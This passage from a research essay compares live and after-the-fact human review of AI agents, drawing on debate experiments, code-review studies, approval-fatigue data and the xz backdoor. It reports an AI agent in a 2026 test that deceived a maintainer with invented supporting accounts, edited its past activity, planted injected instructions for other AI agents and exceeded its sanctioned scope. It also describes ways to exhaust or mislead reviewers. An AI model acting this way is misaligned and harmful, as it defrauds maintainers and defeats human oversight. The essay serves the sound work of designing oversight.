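Two newer experiments with human judges and AI debaters show the current state of the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy after each round.

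In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges read finished debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge gave an answer, read one debate and answered again.

| Experiment | Role of the human judge in the debate | Correct answers before and after debate | Correct answers before and after consultancy |
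|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Questions the debaters | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Reads a finished debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The judges who only read gained 16 points and those who asked questions gained 7, but this doesn't mean that reading is better, because the experiments used different topics, AI models and participants. Carro's debate judges also started below the 50 percent they would have reached by guessing, so they had more room to improve. Still, the two results show that people can benefit from a debate without taking part in it.

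Judges could also question the adviser in Rahman's consultancy sessions, which show that questions can give little protection against a single misleading adviser. Among judges who started with the right answer and then met an adviser arguing for the wrong one, only 49.3 percent still had the right answer at the end. For judges with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5 percent.

Debate reduced this damage. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. Both arrangements were live, so the improvement must have come from having an opponent.

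Experiments with AI judges give more direct evidence on whether asking questions helps a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In preliminary runs, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy. Elasky and colleagues describe this as consistent with what Khan's team found, and they left questions out of their main experiments.

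In those experiments, debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique of the finished solution, which a company can obtain after its agent has stopped.

The other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it, gained nothing. A developer could make the same mistake by weighing an AI reviewer's comment about a specific fault as a second opinion, instead of running a test that could confirm the fault.

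AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate. In Carro's experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. These results are a reason to be cautious about replacing the human reader with a cheaper model, as training often does.

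According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 experiment by Wells and others found that training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. A finished debate can therefore still contain tricks that worked on earlier judges. But Carro and colleagues also cite the first evidence, from Kenton and others in the same year, that debate training leads to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

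### What a reader gives up

A judge who can't ask questions may be left with a doubt that neither debater addressed, which matters most when the judge has no other source of information. Michael's judges couldn't open the story, so asking a question was one of the few ways to get a missing passage. A developer can usually run the invoicing software instead of asking whether it works. But if the code doesn't show why the agent dropped support for the old invoice format, the developer has to rely on the session log or restart the agent.

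Readers can partly compensate by judging independently and then combining their verdicts. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate for up to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. Independent voting is easy with a finished transcript because any number of people can read it. A team doing batch review could have each person record a verdict before any discussion.

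Judges were also more often right when they were more confident. After reading a debate, they were right in 61.3 percent of all judgements and in 75.0 percent of those where they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Just over a quarter of the judgements met that threshold. A company could release only the changes that reviewers feel sure about and inspect the others more closely, although a quarter of the confident judgements were wrong.

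### Changing only the delay

None of these experiments held the text constant and changed only when people read it. The conversations and written messages also differed in wording and probably in length. The version of the AI that wrote at human speed also wrote less. The follow-ups measured how long an effect lasted after people had seen the argument, not what happened when they had to wait to see it.

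A cleaner experiment would record live conversations between overseers and an agent that sometimes argues for a wrong answer. Three other groups would read the transcripts. The first would read and decide immediately, the second would read and decide the next day, and the third would read immediately but decide the next day. Comparing the live overseers with the first group would show the effect of taking part in the conversation. Comparing the first group with the second would show whether waiting before reading matters, and comparing the first with the third would show the value of time to think.

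Holding the text constant would leave out one effect of delay. The agent in the transcripts would have written for someone who could reply, and an agent that expects no reply may write differently. To measure that effect as well, researchers would need another group of readers whose agent had worked alone, but the text that group read would no longer match the transcripts.

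## Code review in conversation and after the fact

The closest thing to a comparison between reviewers who discuss the work and reviewers who only read it comes from software engineering. Programmers have checked one another's code in both ways for decades, and since the 1990s researchers have counted the faults found each way. But nearly all of this research concerns honest authors. Evidence about authors who pressure reviewers comes mainly from two real attacks, one by people and one by an AI agent.

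On GitHub, an author starts a review by opening a pull request, a page that proposes a change and shows the lines it would add and delete. In a discussion thread, other developers can question a particular line, ask for a correction or approve the change, and the author can reply or upload a new version. The maintainer, who is responsible for the software, then merges the change into the main version or rejects it. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually join the thread, including people the maintainer has never met.

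Hours may pass between comments in a code review, which gives the reviewer time to read. But if an agent wrote the code, the review counts as delayed inspection only after the agent has stopped, because until then it can answer each objection.

### What inspection meetings add

Before these tools existed, companies often inspected software in meetings. Each member of a small team first studied the document alone. The team then went through it together, and the author fixed the faults they found. Meetings took a lot of expensive time, so researchers asked whether they revealed faults that people reading alone would miss.

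Lawrence Votta examined 20 design inspections at AT&T and reported that reviewers found only about 5 percent of the faults at the meeting and the rest beforehand. Votta, Adam Porter and others later studied more than 100 code inspections at AT&T and reported an average of 33 percent found at the meeting. In many of those meetings reviewers found no new faults, while in some the share was as high as 80 percent.

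McCarthy, Porter and colleagues (1995), in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, looked for an explanation in the notes from the later study. They could do this for 40 percent of the inspections, and in these only 30 percent of the faults first found at a meeting came up during or just after a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have noticed some of the others because they were looking at the code a second time. A fair test of meetings therefore has to give a second look to reviewers who don't meet, too.

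The researchers ran such a test with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two requirements documents, which set out what a program should do. One, for a steam generator's water-level monitor, had 42 known faults, and the other, for a car's cruise control, had 26. Teams that read the document only to prepare, then looked for faults together, found 19 percent of them. Teams whose members searched alone and then met found 23 percent. When the members searched alone twice and never met, their combined lists contained 46 percent.

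The experiment covered only 13 team inspections, and McCarthy and colleagues called it preliminary. Meetings did better on 12 of the 68 faults, but with so few teams this could be chance. Porter later repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers, and inspections without meetings again found more faults.

Johnson and Tjahjono (1998) ran a separate experiment with 24 groups of three, reported in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*. Reviews with a meeting took significantly more effort but did not find significantly more defects. However, they produced fewer false alarms, and the participants preferred them. Porter and Philip Johnson later re-analysed their two experiments together in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* and found that the results were similar in many respects.

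In a meeting, a team may also drop a defect that one member had noticed. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the defects that 31 teams had found in a requirements document before and after meeting to discuss it. The members' combined individual findings were significantly better than the team's final list for every class of defect.

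These experiments mostly used students and requirements documents. *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections* (Perpich, Perry and colleagues, 1997) uses records of almost 3,000 code inspections by working programmers at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. Reviewers recorded faults at their own desks in some inspections and brought them to a meeting in others.

| Code | How reviewers reported faults | Inspections | Faults per inspection | Faults per 1,000 lines |
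|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | At a meeting | 441 | 8.8 | 29 |
| New | From their desks | 202 | 10.1 | 30 |
| Repaired | At a meeting | 197 | 0.43 | 3.7 |
| Repaired | From their desks | 2,152 | 0.16 | 3.1 |

In new code, desk reviewers found more faults per inspection, but they also had more code to read, and the two methods were almost equal per line. In repaired code, meetings found slightly more faults per line. The difference was statistically significant, but Perpich and colleagues considered it too small to matter. Nobody assigned the inspections at random, though, and teams may have kept meetings for the repairs that worried them. The repairs that went to a meeting were on average more than twice as long as the others.

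Together, these studies suggest that reviewers who read separately miss few, if any, of the faults they would have found in a meeting. They do not show that separate reading protects reviewers from a manipulative author. McCarthy and colleagues planted no faults in their documents, and the people who wrote the documents did not attend the meetings. The students were talking to one another, and nobody in the room had a reason to hide anything.

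A dishonest author could exploit some of the things that make discussion useful. Meetings reduce false alarms, perhaps because someone can explain why an apparent fault is harmless. In the invoicing case, the agent could use the same opportunity to explain away the deleted test. Written review can have this weakness too. With Lucent's online review tool, reviewers attached notes to lines of code, the author decided what to do about each note, and a moderator checked the decisions. This works well if the author wants to fix the faults. When the author is an agent, the company would do better to have a person decide which objections need action.

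### Reading a change before or after the merge

Reviewers who read a change separately can still do so before or after it takes effect. *What is Code Review?*, from the code-review tool Review Board, says that reviewing before the merge catches mistakes before they become part of the product, but development may take longer.

Both methods have a long history in open-source software. In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (2014), Rigby, German and colleagues examined the review policies of 25 projects and the email archives of six, including Linux and the Apache web server. Most projects reviewed changes before adding them to the shared code. Some also let trusted developers add changes first and receive comments later.

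The rules for review before a commit varied. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, required two reviewers for every change, so its reviewers were a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. On Apache, a core developer could post a change, set a deadline for objections and treat silence as approval, so the reviewers there were a switch. An agent working under the Apache rule could get a change approved without persuading anyone if everyone was too busy to look.

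Four of the projects (Apache, Subversion, FreeBSD and KDE) had usable records of reviews done after a commit. The median time to the first response ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 hours across these projects. Only 2 to 3 percent of the issues came up more than a week after the commit. Reviewers were no quicker with changes still waiting to be committed, for which the median first response took 2.3 to 6.5 hours.

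These figures may make reviewing afterwards look safer than it is, because they include discovery times only for problems that someone raised. Reviewers discussed between 3 and 8 percent of commits. Developers on these projects tended to reply only when they had something to add, so the archives don't show whether a commit without replies was read and accepted or never read.

The projects also let only people they knew commit code before review. For commits reviewed afterward, the author's median time with the project was 558 to 1,269 days, compared with 275 to 564 days for changes reviewed beforehand. The commits reviewed afterward were also short, with a median of 12 to 35 lines. A company that lets a new agent merge a night's work before review gives it more freedom than these projects gave most human contributors.

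A change that everyone ignores normally stays out of the software if review comes before the commit, but stays in if review comes after. FreeBSD's developers never responded to 66 percent of the changes proposed on its mailing list, compared with 3 percent for Subversion.

Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Pre Commit Reviews and Post Commit Reviews Using Process Simulation*, used a computer model of software teams to compare the two methods. They concluded that the better choice depends on the team's circumstances and that in many situations there is no practically relevant difference. This result is more useful to a team worried about delays and ordinary mistakes than to one worried about sabotage, because with post-commit review a malicious change can do harm before anyone reviews it.

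### The xz Utils backdoor

In 2024, an attack on a small open-source project showed how people can pressure a reviewer over a long period. Many Linux systems use xz Utils, a set of file-compression programs that Lasse Collin had maintained for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful changes. The following year, other accounts with little history complained on the mailing list that changes were waiting too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had limited time and had been struggling with his mental health. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the power to publish new versions.

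In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it almost five weeks later after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux. Researchers suspect that the people behind Jia Tan also ran the complaining accounts, but nobody has publicly identified them.

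Waiting did not protect Collin from this pressure, because the accounts were complaining that review was slow. Their campaign also aimed to get Jia Tan the ability to publish new versions, after which the attackers no longer needed Collin's approval for each change.

### An AI agent that invented its own supporters

An AI agent tried something similar in July 2026, over days instead of years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents attempt cybersecurity challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two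 in one run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a diagram from the institute's technical paper that follows this attempt over 34.5 hours. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It opened a pull request titled "Fix crash by adding fallback" and wrote that it had reviewed the change itself and believed it was ready to merge. It then emailed both maintainers under invented names. It also posted a fake bug report with instructions that would have made any AI coding agent processing the report run a script.

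Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a program for scanning computer networks, and interviewed Sinan Can Demir, the computer science student in Texas who noticed the malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page. Demir had been looking for projects to contribute to after failing to get a summer internship.

The agent replied from its original account, miraholt31, that the change was harmless. It also used a second account, under the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, to claim that she had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to the summary of the model's reasoning quoted by Willison, the agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own reply so that it would look like independent feedback. The agent then used its original account to thank the second one for its "independent verification". AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier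 activity to make it appear harmless and considered returning under another identity.

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked the code with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The creator of myNetwork eventually agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons".

AISI's report credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. But according to Reuters, the public warning came from Demir, a stranger who happened to be reading the project's pull requests, which suggests that the project was luckier than the report implies. Reuters couldn't reach the project's creator, so it is unclear whether the project would have rejected the change without Demir. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

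Although the change remained a proposal throughout, the review was not a delayed inspection, because the agent was still running and could use the waiting time to apply more pressure. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent created the second account after the maintainer had not accepted the change. If the maintainer had put off the decision for another day, the agent might have sent more emails and invented more engineers.

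AISI was also slow to discover what its agents were doing. They took their first unsanctioned actions on July 25, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

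The institute is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen, along with tighter limits on internet access. This moves towards live oversight, but it needn't give the agent anyone to argue with, because a monitor can block an email without discussing the reasons. AISI could also have held each outgoing message until a person had read it, in which case the invented engineer would never have reached Demir.

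### How much the incident proves

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

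AISI can't yet be sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This uncertainty matters more for judging the model's motives than for judging the danger to reviewers, because Demir received the same misleading comments either way.

Outside experts disagreed about how surprising the incident was. Willison thought it unsurprising that agents with internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several companies had chosen routes their operators had not authorised. He considered AISI's experiment reasonable, but said that purpose-built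 monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter: "You just don't test without monitoring."

The incident is good evidence that an agent can pressure a reviewer in several ways without being specifically instructed to. It can't be used to estimate how often coding agents would do this in ordinary work, and AISI has found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It also doesn't show how much a delay would have helped, because the maintainer never faced the same agent after it had stopped.

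### Urgency, support and edited history

Suppose the invoicing agent leaves a similar thread overnight. It asks the developer to merge the change before the month's invoices go out, a second account says the code is fine, and the agent has rewritten its original explanation. The company holds the change, stops the agent, and has the developer read everything in the morning.

The hold makes it easier to ignore the request to hurry, and the stopped agent can't send another reminder. A fixed time for batch review would also help with complaints like the one Collin received, since a change that waits until the scheduled hour isn't late. But if the invoices really have to go out that day, the deadline will still pressure the developer. The hold also does little for a developer who approves almost everything, as people often do when agents ask permission to run commands.

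The comment from the second account is still there in the morning, but stopping the agent does prevent a third account from appearing as soon as the developer expresses a doubt. The delay also gives the developer time to check when the accounts were created and whether anyone at the company knows the people behind them. A company can remove most of the problem by counting only approvals from accounts it has issued to its own staff. Reading the code before the comment thread would also help.

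Delay can make an edited history more misleading. Someone who watches a thread live may see a claim before the agent changes it, but a developer who arrives the next morning may see only the final version, which the agent has had all night to improve. To prevent this, the company has to save each version somewhere the agent can't alter it. Such records helped people reconstruct the myNetwork incident. AISI had transcripts of its agents' runs, and Reuters confirmed Demir's account through archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

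A hold may also give the agent less reason to apply pressure. The agent in AISI's test wanted the maintainer's approval because it thought the merged code would help it solve the challenge. If it had known that nobody would merge anything until its run was over, it would have lost that reason, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle does.

As with the Oracle, though, one run can help another. An agent in the AISI test left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. The diagram Willison describes also includes a fake automated message, meant for the next agent, which said that the pull request was already approved and waiting to be merged. Stopping each agent before review would not have removed any of this. Before the next run starts, a company would also have to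 delete what earlier runs left behind or keep later agents from reading it.

A developer is in the strongest position when the change is unmerged and the agent is stopped. If the change still looks doubtful after an hour's reading, the developer can reject it without proving that anything is wrong. The creator of myNetwork had this option, even though the agent was still active. Linux distributors did not have it when they learned of the xz backdoor, because the malicious version was already on users' machines and they had to get it removed.

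Even a calm reading can miss malicious code. The attackers behind the xz backdoor hid parts of it in files that looked like test data. They put the script that activated it only in the packages that users downloaded, so a reviewer could not have found that script in the public copy of the code, however long they spent. For the invoicing software, the developer therefore needs to review the pull request and also inspect and test the exact package that the company will install, in an isolated environment.

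## Approving each step or reviewing in batches

A developer can spend an hour on one doubtful change to the invoicing software. But an agent under live oversight can also ask for hundreds of smaller decisions in a long session. People who answer that many requests tend to stop reading them closely, a tendency researchers call approval fatigue.

A company can respond by grouping the decisions, by delaying them until the agent has stopped, or by doing both.

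| | One decision at a time | Decisions in groups |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent is running | Approve each command | Approve a plan, or check several steps during a pause |
| After the agent has stopped | Read each finished change as it arrives | Read the night's changes together in the morning |

Grouping approvals reduces interruptions, but only delaying the review stops the agent from answering the reviewer's objections. For example, if a developer approves a whole plan instead of fifty separate steps, the agent can still argue about that one decision.

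### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if 99 commands in 100 were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

A better measure comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

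At these rates, if 10 of an agent's 1,000 prompts were dangerous, people would stop between one and two of them and the automated check would stop about nine. Using both would add little to the check alone, because the testers refused only six commands that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

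Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would score 100 percent. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its check blocked in the experiment.

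### Why prompts are hard to judge

Some prompts don't give even an alert reviewer enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script.

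Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Developers also design agents to try another approach after a refusal, which can lead to more requests. An agent trying to delete the invoicing test may need only one approval, so the developer has to refuse every version of the request to keep the test.

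Careful reading of the finished code doesn't make up for careless approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on self-reports and did not aim for a representative sample, but it identifies a problem that would remain under delayed inspection. If an agent opens a file of customer passwords overnight, the code reviewed the next morning may show no sign of it, so the reviewer also needs a log of what the agent did.

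### Asking less often

A company could hope that people who answer fewer prompts will think harder about each one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three arrangements on 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

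| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first, but did not block more of the unrequested actions. Their prompts may have been harder, since the model had already allowed eight actions that the assigned task required. People in the third group could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81 percent of them. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

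The whole task took about two minutes of each person's attention, so the experiment can't show how tiredness builds up over a day. It does show that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to make people judge them better.

Companies can also cut approval prompts by limiting what the agent can damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, removed 84 percent of Claude Code's prompts. This approach works only if the company has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

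People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans and 3 percent of its permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted something different, so the figure doesn't show that they noticed more dangers. An agent can also depart from its plan or describe it too vaguely. For example, a developer who approves a plan to "tidy up the invoicing tests" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent delete any of them.

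A company can instead have the agent pause after several steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested this with 48 people and a simulated agent that did tasks such as filling a shopping cart. Participants checked the work either only at the end or also at a few points along the way. The researchers chose these points with a formula that balanced the time each check would take against the time people might lose finding a mistake and having the agent redo its work. In a 12-step task with a 91 percent chance of getting each step right, only about a third of runs will contain no mistakes (0.91^12 = 0.32).

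With the extra checks, tasks took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, and each check was 38 percent shorter. Tasks with an early mistake accounted for most of the time saved. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task slightly slower.

Zhou and colleagues measured time, not the share of mistakes that people found. Their agent made honest mistakes, and for such an agent their results support checking small groups of steps during the run. But a pause lets a manipulative agent learn what the reviewer objects to. The company could limit this by letting the reviewer choose only "continue" or "stop" at each pause, although the agent would then receive no correction.

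### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, asking a person about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation, not an experiment on people. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity, C, and then becomes less reliable with each further review. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

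r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100 percent up to the 25th review, 60 percent at the 45th and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that an AI model had scored for risk. The system allowed the low-scoring actions and sent the others to the reviewer. At a capacity of 25, sending everything to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the highest-scoring 64 percent reduced this to 42 percent, even though the system then allowed some dangerous actions without review.

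An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40 percent chance of approval when the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

These results depend on the assumed formula for how reviewers tire. Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. But the formula is useful for separating delay from workload, because it counts reviews regardless of when they happen. Reviewing sixty requests the next morning would tire this reviewer as much as reviewing them during the day. Batch review would help only if it led to fewer decisions or gave the reviewer's attention time to recover, and the model leaves out recovery.

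### Attention within a batch

Medicine offers some evidence that uninterrupted batches can help. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a study of breast cancer screening, cites earlier research in which radiologists who read mammograms this way called back fewer women for further tests without finding fewer cancers. But the study also says that reading hundreds in a row could be expected to cause fatigue. Mammograms also resemble one another much more than code changes do, so a programmer may gain less from reading many together.

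In software, a defect's place in the batch can affect whether reviewers find it. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which 106 people reviewed code containing two planted defects in separate files. The researchers switched the order of the files for some participants. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64 percent lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers would find the defect in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last. Order made no difference for the other defect.

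The same study examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files shown later received fewer comments. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so an agent that names its own files can partly control which ones people read last. A company could reduce this advantage by shuffling the files or having a second reviewer start at the end. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that researchers still know little about how much file order affects the quality of the finished software.

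Reviewing one item after another can be dull even without interruptions. In a three-month study by Faas and colleagues, tutors could choose when to review a learning assistant's conversations with its 159 students. They found the workload manageable but called the task "boring", "tiring" and "like a chore", and they skipped most of the 2,493 interactions.

The tutors also couldn't tell whether their feedback was changing anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and the assistant's instructions changed only once in response to it. Reviewers who never see a result have little reason to keep reading carefully, and delay makes this problem more likely by separating their work from its effects.

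Two tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover several. Grouping might also help reviewers judge consistently, since one tutor realised that they had seen the same thing as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. But comparing cases can't settle what the assistant should do, and the tutors wanted a shared standard. The study shows how batch review can become tedious, but it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show how much tedium affects detection.

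### Time to check and lost context

Someone who reads a finished run can compare the agent's account with other evidence. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) calls this a "cross-check". For example, its participants compared an agent's output with the original request or reran one step to see whether the result matched. A live reviewer can do this too, but the agent has to wait or continue unsupervised during the check.

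However, a reviewer who returns to a run later may have forgotten what the agent was supposed to do, or may struggle to find the important step in a long log. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), one participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Another had asked an agent to order a pizza. The log listed three items as added, but the shopping cart contained two. The participant believed the log, although checking the cart would have revealed the mistake.

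The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the earlier studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A manipulative agent could exploit this by leaving a log that looks methodical, which the reader would have no reason to doubt without checking the result.

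Reviewers also run out of time to check when work arrives faster than they can read it. Suppose the invoicing company's agents finish 40 changes each night, and each takes 15 minutes to review properly, for a total of 10 hours. A developer with four hours a day for review can check 16 of them, so the queue grows by 24 changes a day. The developer could finish the whole batch by spending six minutes on each change, but would have to skim. If the company holds every change until someone reads it, a growing queue also gives colleagues a reason to demand faster approval.

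The company could avoid this by having its agents produce no more than its reviewers can read. It could also divide the reviews among more people, although each would need to know the software well enough to judge the changes.

### Keeping reviewers alert

People may get worse at reviewing an agent's work the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave a task to automation get less practice at it and gradually lose the skill and awareness they need to notice when something goes wrong. A developer who hasn't written invoicing code for a year may struggle to review it, even when well rested. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies of automation, and it does not test how quickly people who supervise agents lose these abilities.

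Mitchell and colleagues also describe how approvals from tired reviewers could affect training. If a company treats each approval as a sign of good work, it will reward whatever gets past those reviewers, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent may then produce more of them. Delaying review doesn't prevent this, because an approval given at the end of a long morning's batch can distort training as much as one given in the middle of a live session.

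They recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and then show all the related changes together. They also suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They think reading outputs alone misses some errors, so they also want people to assess agents' actions during the run. They offer no experiment comparing these arrangements.

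A company can test its own reviewers by planting known errors in the agent's work, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of reviewer or more training. Managers should be careful about judging individuals from a few tests, though, because a reviewer who catches only half of planted errors has a one in eight chance of catching three in a row.

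The company would also have to plant errors at different points in the batch and remove them before releasing anything. To learn whether its reviewers are easy to mislead, it would need to plant misleading explanations as well as faulty code. It could delete a working test from the invoicing software and call the deletion "cleanup" in the summary. The company could then measure the effects of fatigue and delay separately by varying when reviewers see this change. Some would see it early in the day and others after reviewing fifty others, and some would read it live and others the next morning.

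## Evaluations graded after the run has ended

Developers test agents with evaluations, which are tasks whose results the developers know how to check. In many evaluations, the grader sees the work only after the agent has stopped and has never communicated with the agent.

Suppose a developer wants to know how well an agent repairs invoicing software. The developer copies the software, adds a fault that crashes the page for customers with old invoices, and asks the agent to fix the copy. When the agent stops, the evaluation software stores the final files and a transcript, which Anthropic's engineering guidance defines as the complete record of the attempt, including the agent's outputs, tool calls and reasoning. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another AI model, then uses these to score the attempt, such as 1 if the page works and 0 if it doesn't. Agents behave differently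 from run to run, so the developer repeats the task and averages the scores.

Grading can take place long after the run. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool, normally scores each run automatically but can also store the run unscored and grade the log later. Developers can then try several graders on the same runs without repeating them.

An agent's account of a run may not match the result. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose final message says the flight has been booked. The outcome is whether the reservation exists, which a grader can't tell from that message alone.

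### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on how finished work can mislead people, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with RLHF and compared how often people approved the models' wrong outputs before and after the training.

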